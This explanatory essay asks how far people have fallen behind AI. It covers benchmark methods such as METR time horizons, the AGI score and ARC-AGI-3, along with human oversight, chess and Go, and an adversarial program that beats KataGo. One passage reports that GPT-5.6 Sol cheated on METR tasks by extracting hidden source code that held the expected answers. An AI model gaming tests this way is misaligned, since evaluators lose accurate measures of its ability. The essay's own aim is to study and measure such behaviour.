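# Are people already falling behind AI? What the gap means in practice and how it can be measured

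## What it would mean for people to fall behind AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people would otherwise need their minds, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. For most of its history, it was worse than a competent person at almost everything except calculation and a few games. The most capable systems now beat experts at some intellectual work but still fail at other tasks that many people find easy. Whether people are therefore "falling behind" is disputed, and much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the phrase. Some use it to mean that a machine scores higher than a person on a test, while others mean that people have lost an ability, a job or a say in what happens to them.

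### Which people, which task, which conditions

The claim "AI is better than people at diagnosis" can't be judged until it specifies which people, which diagnoses, and how much time and help each side had. Aguilera Briones (2026), a researcher in business administration, makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities, in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The paper tests one claim against several families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions that count task performance, but failed under those that require broad competence, a complete psychological profile or quick learning of new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions, which require evidence that machines have actually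 replaced labor. One person did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are not very reliable. But because the systems and the evidence were the same throughout, the variation across definitions is hard to dismiss.

The human baseline is the measured performance of the people an AI is compared with, who may be typical adults, experts, the best person alive, a team, or someone with good tools. The capability gap is the difference between how well the AI and those people do the same task under stated conditions. The baseline usually comes from whoever built the test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey of the leading systems, uses reference scores in its charts that each test's authors published, and it identifies the scores for two of the tests as expert scores. Results above "human level" on the same chart may therefore be comparisons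 with different groups of people.

Results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which memorized knowledge is little help, show how much the choice of human baseline matters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that essentially every puzzle could be solved by at least some people, but only 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded. An AI system that solved 80% of the puzzles would be well ahead of the typical human attempt but still behind people as a group.

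Whether people or AI do better on a task can depend on how much time they have. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the best AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step) scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. These scores come from the Stanford AI Index of 2025 and are for systems that are now old, but a comparison made today would still need to state its time limit.

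Reliability matters at least as much, because an agent that can sometimes do a day's work may be dependable only on much shorter tasks. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by the length of its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of roughly nine minutes. Real agents do not fail at a perfectly constant rate, and Margondai and colleagues put the 80% horizon nearer a quarter of the 50% horizon.

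Comparisons between people and AI also depend on which tools and colleagues the people can use. In one experiment that the same review discusses, 21 physicians averaged 20% on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while an AI system scored between 80% and 85.5%. The physicians were generalists, and the experimenters did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The experiment is a fair test of an AI system against a generalist working alone from memory, but a poor test of one against a hospital. Cost figures deserve similar suspicion. The popular claim that AI does professional tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper covers only the price of running the model and omits the hours people spend specifying the job and checking the result.

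The word "falling" implies movement, but a person can lose ground without changing if AI improves. Margondai and colleagues reject the unqualified claim that the gap between people and AI is widening, arguing that on time horizons AI was behind professionals and catching up. They do accept that AI's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while the human baseline does not improve.

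### Five meanings of falling behind

People fall behind in *performance* when an AI system does a task better than some stated group of them, as when a phone app translates a rental contract more accurately than a tenant who learned the language at school. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine doesn't need superior intelligence to do this, because speed and precision are often enough. He described checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training but were clumsy at finishing off a game. Researchers now use the term jaggedness for this unevenness, in which a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that look similar.

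People fall behind in *understanding* when they cannot explain what AI produces. The comprehension gap is the difference between what AI has correctly produced and what any person understands. For example, a program may fit every class at a school into the available rooms without any teacher being able to say why mathematics had to move to Thursday. Any teacher can still check the timetable by confirming that no room holds two classes at once, even though none of them could have made or explained it.

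A person who works alongside AI may also fall behind in *contribution*, as when an editor corrects machine-made subtitles and introduces more mistakes than they fix. The hope is for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, but experiments have often failed to find it. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the stronger partner alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed the stronger partner by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Most of these experiments used simple classifiers rather than today's language models, and their results varied a great deal, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current systems.

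People fall behind in *skill* when they do worse unaided than they used to. An example is a driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years and can no longer cross town without it. This is usually called deskilling, and the evidence on it is mixed. Studies link habitual GPS use to weaker spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years. Pilots of automated aircraft largely keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Calculators seem to have had the opposite effect. Meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that they improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

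Finally, people can fall behind in *influence*, the power to change an outcome. For example, a bank's software might wrongly refuse a loan, and the branch manager who spots the error might have no way to overturn the decision. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which people across society slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

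It is usually a mistake to infer one of these from another. People can be outperformed without getting worse, as the students were by their calculators at long division while they became better at mathematics. The driver has lost a skill but arrives sooner than before, so a log of journey times would show only improvement. The bank manager can lose influence to a program that makes more mistakes than the manager did, if head office likes it because it is cheap. An editor may understand every line of the subtitles and still add nothing to them.

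### When a gap becomes a concern

The worry that people will fall behind their machines predates today's AI. The German philosopher Günther Anders (1956), in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*), described people as lagging behind their own products and called this gap, which he thought widened daily, the "Promethean gap," after the Titan who gave humanity fire. Anders's chief example was the hydrogen bomb, which people could build but could not adequately imagine in use. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists further gaps in the book, between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience. The American computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, predicted an enormously productive partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. But Licklider expected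 this to be an interim stage before machines came to dominate thinking, lasting perhaps 15 years, and added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500." The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a time when machines would design all later machines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could build a better one, which could do the same in turn, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us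 how to keep it under control" (quoted in Gizmodo).

Many gaps between people and machines hurt nothing but pride. Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* retells a 1942 diary entry in which Anders watched a companion at a technology museum hide his hands behind his back when the machines started up, as though ashamed of them, though his hands were as useful as before. A gap becomes a concern when people rely on something that works only if they keep up, often without anyone having noticed that it does. For example, a reviewer catches mistakes in a report because the reviewer knows about as much as its author. A translator earns a living because nothing cheaper is as good. An operator can stop a faulty machine because it runs slowly enough to watch. Citizens keep some influence over their government partly because it needs their work and their taxes.

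Wiener argued that even if a machine is open to human criticism in principle, the criticism may come too late to do any good. A bottle factory that runs at maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have shut the factory down at any point in those months, but didn't know it was necessary. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance.

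Anders was not sure that people could manage that, or that they should have to. Products were perhaps changing too fast and requiring the impossible of people, whose imagination, emotion and responsibility can stretch only so far. If so, the machines' pace is at least as much of a problem as people's slowness, and more training will not close the gap. Dawsey, who writes from the socialist left, objects that Anders blames mechanization when he should blame capitalism, and that he loses sight of the conflict between workers and owners by treating the failure as one that all humans share. The objection has force even for readers who don't share Dawsey's politics. When the bank's software refuses the loan, the borrower and the branch manager have lost influence, but the bank's directors may have gained some.

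### Four questions to ask of any case

These distinctions come down to four questions, which apply equally to a chess program and a hospital.

1. *Who is ahead, and by how much?* An answer has to name the people, the task and the conditions. It should also name whoever did the measuring, because, as Margondai and colleagues note, most of the strongest headline results come from companies grading their own systems.

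2. *Can people check the result?* The timetable shows that people can sometimes check what they do not understand, so this needs its own test. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many the reviewers catch.

3. *Do people add anything?* Finding out takes three measurements: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. A trial without the AI alone can show that the person benefited from the help, but not that the AI benefited from the person. Repeating the measurement of the person alone after a few years also reveals any deskilling, which would in time change the answer to the question about checking as well.

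4. *Who can reverse the decision?* Formal rules are weak evidence here. Green, whose 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms Margondai and colleagues cite, concluded that people largely cannot do the overseeing those policies ask of them. A useful answer names someone who has the authority to change the outcome, and who would learn of the mistake while there was still time to use it.

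## How AI is tested against people, and where the tests run out

Claims that AI is ahead of people usually rest on test scores, but the tests use people in very different ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts to measure how long a task is. The "AGI score" uses an educated adult as the standard AI has to reach. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, compares AI directly with human players, and by September 2026 an AI system was beating the typical player on nearly every level.

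### People as a clock

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Researchers collect self-contained computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. For most tasks, they hire professionals with about five years' experience to do the work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

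An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, running from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The curve uses a logarithmic scale for task length, so the step from one hour to two is the same size as the step from two to four. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success on the curve is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

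A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The people who were timed were also new to each project, like a freelancer or a new hire, and someone who already knew the code would often have needed less time.

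OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, makes a good worked example. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdko, a forum user who posted the figures at the time. Those two points fix the whole curve. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of *t* minutes, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (137 / *t*)^0.815

The left-hand side is the odds of success, which are even for a task that takes a person 137 minutes and four to one for a 25-minute task. For an eight-hour task they drop to about 0.36 to one, a success rate of just over 26%. The formula gives a 99% success rate for a task that takes a person about half a minute.

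METR has not measured that last figure. Doing so would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If a design mistake made one task in fifty impossible, no system could score above 98%. The half-minute estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. If GPT-5's risk of failure were constant from minute to minute, the same horizon would imply 99% success on tasks of about two minutes, but only 9% on an eight-hour task. Both curves agree at 137 minutes, and the further a task's length is from that point, the more its estimated success rate depends on the choice of curve rather than on GPT-5's performance.

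GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, but its reliability varies widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding what to delegate to it would need to know which tasks fall into which group, and the horizon doesn't provide that information.

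Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, when METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, although the model had not changed. Errors in the human times affect the estimates too. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for them raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between workers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

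The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. It does depend on the tasks, though. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days with its old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one.

It is harder to say how much improvement a doubling represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI research has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Hours don't appear to work this way either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Getting from a three-minute horizon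 to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. AI systems have certainly been completing longer and longer tasks, but that doesn't mean their ability has been doubling on the same schedule.

### When the tasks are too short

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. This mattered little while the best systems could manage only tasks of an hour or two, but by early 2026 they had reached the longest tasks in the set. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January Cotra had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence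 interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In June, METR (2026) estimated three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. On some tasks the model had exploited loopholes instead of doing the work, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of such cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Counting these attempts as failures, METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that extended to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes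 gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, and relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with METR's newest measurements. Its full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand, from the news site The Information, but they fit the earlier trend.

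The update also includes tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. Models designed new AI tests for METR's own researchers to judge, and none of the designs convinced them. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. How long they take is not the main obstacle in tasks like these, since a philosopher can grade an argument in a few minutes.

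METR's evaluators also have to rely more on their own judgment. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The evaluators based this mainly on the model's performance in one exercise, which involved training a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic told them in a questionnaire and an interview. This evidence is closer to expert opinion than to measurement, though it may well be the best available.

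### People as a finish line

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. To measure that breadth, it adapts the tests psychologists give to people. It covers ten abilities, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-supported model of how human mental abilities divide up. Each ability counts for 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 did well on knowledge but scored close to zero on storing long-term memories.

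Averaging the ten abilities makes the total hard to interpret. A system with full marks for nine of them and none for memory storage would score 90%, yet it would be like a colleague who has to relearn the job every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, which is reasonable, but an employer would probably weight the abilities very differently.

The cap on the score for each ability matters more for the question of whether people are falling behind. A system earns at most ten points for mathematics, whether it matches an educated adult or proves theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. The AGI score can therefore show where people are still ahead, but not how far behind they are in other abilities. The project's website also gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for any of the stronger models of 2026, so the 57% describes AI as it stood in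 the summer of 2025.

Since then, engineers have worked around part of the memory problem with software. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search earlier stages of a job that no longer fit in the text it can process at once, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The memory is then arguably in the software rather than the model, but people use notebooks too, and it isn't obvious whether a test should measure the model alone or the model with its software. That choice changed the score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 percentage points.

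### People as opponents

A player starts an ARC-AGI-3 game without knowing the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, counts actions instead of minutes because it wanted to measure how much experience a player needs in order to learn. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public, not chosen for puzzle skill, played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, and an AI loses marks for needing more.

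Some people could solve each game, but not everyone could. OpenAI's researchers estimate from the official records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The low figure makes sense because the baseline leaves out players who never finished the level.

When the test came out, the best AI system scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the foundation's standard interface and 99.9% through one adapted to OpenAI's own features. In a run with the adapted interface, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation's staff had expected people to remain more efficient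 than AI even after AI could solve the games.

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from how the software handled the model's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record grew too long, the software dropped the oldest part. After OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

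OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the foundation's results for Astra support the diagnosis. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% through the standard interface, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Through the adapted interface, which retained what the model had already worked out, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so extra reasoning made little difference.

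The standard interface treats every company's model alike, so it is the better guide to which AI is stronger. The adapted interface seems fairer for comparing AI with people, since human testers could remember what they had already done. Scores from the two should not be mixed, as they are in OpenAI's launch table, which sets Astra's 99.9% on the adapted interface beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard interface, which is still an enormous improvement.

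Human testers were still far cheaper. The foundation paid them about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The computing for Astra's 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay for over a thousand human attempts.

### Saturation and jaggedness

ARC-AGI-3 is now close to saturation, the point at which AI scores so near a test's maximum that the test no longer measures progress. With the adapted interface, a better model could beat Astra's score by at most a tenth of a point. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks.

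A saturated test can hide both how far apart two models are and how often the better one fails. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%, which makes Astra look like a moderate improvement. But the test used security flaws old enough that the models might have seen them in training, so OpenAI built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, so Astra succeeded about seven times as often but still failed on most of the problems.

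The same launch table contains much lower results for Astra, such as 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. The table has columns for six AI systems and none for people, so it cannot show whether AI is above people in mathematics and below them in office work. A score of 41.4% may mean that the model is poor at the work or that the test is very hard. To show that kind of jaggedness, researchers have to set AI and people the same tasks, as METR did with its philosophical arguments.

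Jaggedness can also appear within a single job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of its own research, in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. A manager who had seen only the results for the checks would trust the agents far too much with the coding tasks.

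Much of the unevenness in AI's abilities comes from how easily results can be checked. Developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is rewarded for the successful ones. This works best when a computer can recognize success immediately, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in those two fields, but cautioned that work with less checkable results might not have seen the same speedup. Test designers also like automatic marking, because it is quick and cheap, so they tend to measure AI where it is strongest.

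### Clean tests and messy work

METR's researchers describe most of their tasks as "cleaner" than real work. The instructions are complete, no one else is involved, and a program checks whether the result is right. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when the researchers judged the work as a whole instead of marking it automatically. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too muddled for a colleague to use.

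*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's staff tested AI on their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including newer versions of both, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a small and unusual employer, and its staff were judging whether AI could replace them. Still, the models' shortfall on this work is hard to reconcile with near-perfect scores on other tests.

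Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the gap between tests and work is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from test scores with horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The projected horizons are extrapolations that METR did not measure, and critics say some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If nobody could do a fifth of the tasks, even a perfect system could only just reach 80%. Naam's ratios may therefore be too high, but METR's and Epoch's results also suggest a gap, so some of it is probably real.

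The tests show that people have fallen behind AI in performance on some kinds of mental work. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the best AI needs less experience than a typical player who succeeds. METR's horizons are weaker evidence that AI outperforms people, because an agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time on tasks that skilled people have usually completed. They do show that AI can often complete a day's work or more when the job is self-contained and a computer can check the result. But in all these tests, the AI works without a human partner and its mistakes have no consequences for anyone. The scores therefore don't measure whether a reviewer would catch an error or a manager could cancel a decision.

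## Chess and Go: games in which AI has been ahead for years

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within a few years top players admitted that they could not outplay the best chess programs, or engines, running on an ordinary PC. In Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, AI took the lead in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. AI's lead in both games is now undisputed, so chess and Go offer a rare chance to see what happens to people after machines have overtaken them for good.

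### How big the gap is

Chess ratings follow a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the weaker player's rating is *D* points lower, that player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Suppose a grandmaster is rated 2,800 and an engine 3,610. The difference is 810 points. Dividing that by 400 gives 2.025, and 10 to that power is about 106. The grandmaster's expected score is therefore 1/107, or just under 1%, which is roughly two draws and 98 losses in a hundred games.

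The 810-point gap is the weak point in this calculation. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone in a group would leave them unchanged. People and engines earn their ratings in separate pools, with very few games to connect them. More games between the pools would not help much, because an engine winning all 20 games of a match fits a gap of 1,000 points about as well as a gap of 3,000.

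In Go, too, beating the best humans doesn't show how far ahead a program is. A version of AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017, and a few months later lost 89–11 to its successor, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. The 89–11 score implies a gap of about 360 rating points between the two programs, while the 3–0 score shows only that Ke Jie was behind. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives a program's rating as 5,185 against a human ceiling of 3,900, but only games against other programs could establish the higher figure.

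### How people stopped helping the engines

For some years after Deep Blue, a person with an engine could still beat an engine alone. Freestyle chess tournaments, which began in 2005, let players use any help, including computers, books and grandmasters. Two amateurs with modest American ratings of 1685 and 1398 used three computers to win the first event, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). ChessBase counted about 30 engines playing alone at an event the following year, and none reached the final.

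The amateurs' win suggests that working well with engines is a different skill from playing chess well. Krakowski and colleagues later compared the same players in tournaments for humans, for "centaurs" (teams of people and engines) and for engines. Skill at human-machine play was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill.

The engines soon caught up. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 entrants in a freestyle qualifier (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then finished sixth in the final, which was won by a team led by the programmer Vasik Rajlich (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger engine from 2013 to judge the moves in about 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to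 2008 and as many by computers alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the later engine's preferred move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. So it isn't clear that human-computer teams played better moves overall, even in the years when they were winning tournaments.

The best head-to-head evidence comes from a 2014 tournament with 90 minutes a side, which Nickel (2014) describes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines alone and led by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Elo's formula puts their advantage at about 40 points, but this is uncertain, since a split of wins and losses at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten. The centaurs had also played White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and they could use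 several computers at once. Against one private engine running on unusually powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought people still helped by preparing openings, managing the clock and choosing between engines that disagreed. People also made mistakes that engines did not, such as entering the wrong move. One player missed a winning queen check because several engines rated it a draw. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

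People remained useful alongside engines for longer in slower games. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reported that some players thought people no longer added anything at 90 minutes a game but still did at a day per move. Correspondence chess is played at that slower pace, with games that can last for years and rules that allow engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives an example from 2017, when Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with an opening move whose strength both people and engines had missed.

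Neural-network engines, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, then nearly ended this kind of win. Edwards became the 32nd world correspondence champion with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The next final, which ended in August 2025, produced 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from the death of one player, a former world champion, during the event, and the ten players who benefited shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Software now even chooses between engines, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

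There is no agreed date when humans stopped adding anything to an engine's play. The advantage of including a human was small and uncertain by 2014 in 90-minute games, and it seems to have disappeared around 2020 in games played at a day per move. Even the 126 draws don't settle the matter, because no engine entered that final without a human. If perfect chess is a draw, a person could still improve the analysis slightly without winning any more games.

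### What happened to human skill

Professional Go players got better after machines mastered the game. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's own choice. If the best move gave a 60% chance and the player's move gave 57%, the move scored 97 out of 100. Scores were fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

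The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. After 2016, these novel moves came earlier in the game and improved by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for other moves. Before AI, novel moves had been on average 0.6 points worse than other moves, and afterwards the difference was less than 0.1.

Memorizing the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement, but probably not all of it. The roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. Moves well into the game improved too, when 99% of games had already left every known sequence and players could no longer rely on memorized moves.

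A before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI caused players to improve. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, cite better evidence from a natural experiment in Go. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Their own study of 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players found steady improvement over four decades but no significant effect so far from neural-network engines. Top chess players had been training with strong engines since the 1990s, so they may have had less left to learn.

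Go players have improved, but their openings have not become more varied. Beheim examined 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI disrupted openings only modestly and briefly, and that their diversity has recently declined. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' result because players can begin in similar ways and still depart early from known sequences of moves.

These players learned from programs that do not explain their moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the ideas behind the moves of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if examples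 of it helped another AI learn and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kinds.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
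| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% on the first set of puzzles to 47% on the second. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The sample is tiny, there was no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also simply have learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

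In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king enough that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. A strong player can follow this line once it is on the board. It is much harder to say what the line has in common with other examples of the same "concept", and the researchers admit that their descriptions may miss part of the concept. The grandmasters may have narrowed the gap in performance without fully understanding the concepts.

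### A superhuman program that an amateur can beat

KataGo, which Shin and colleagues used to judge human moves, has a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. Training this program took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late.

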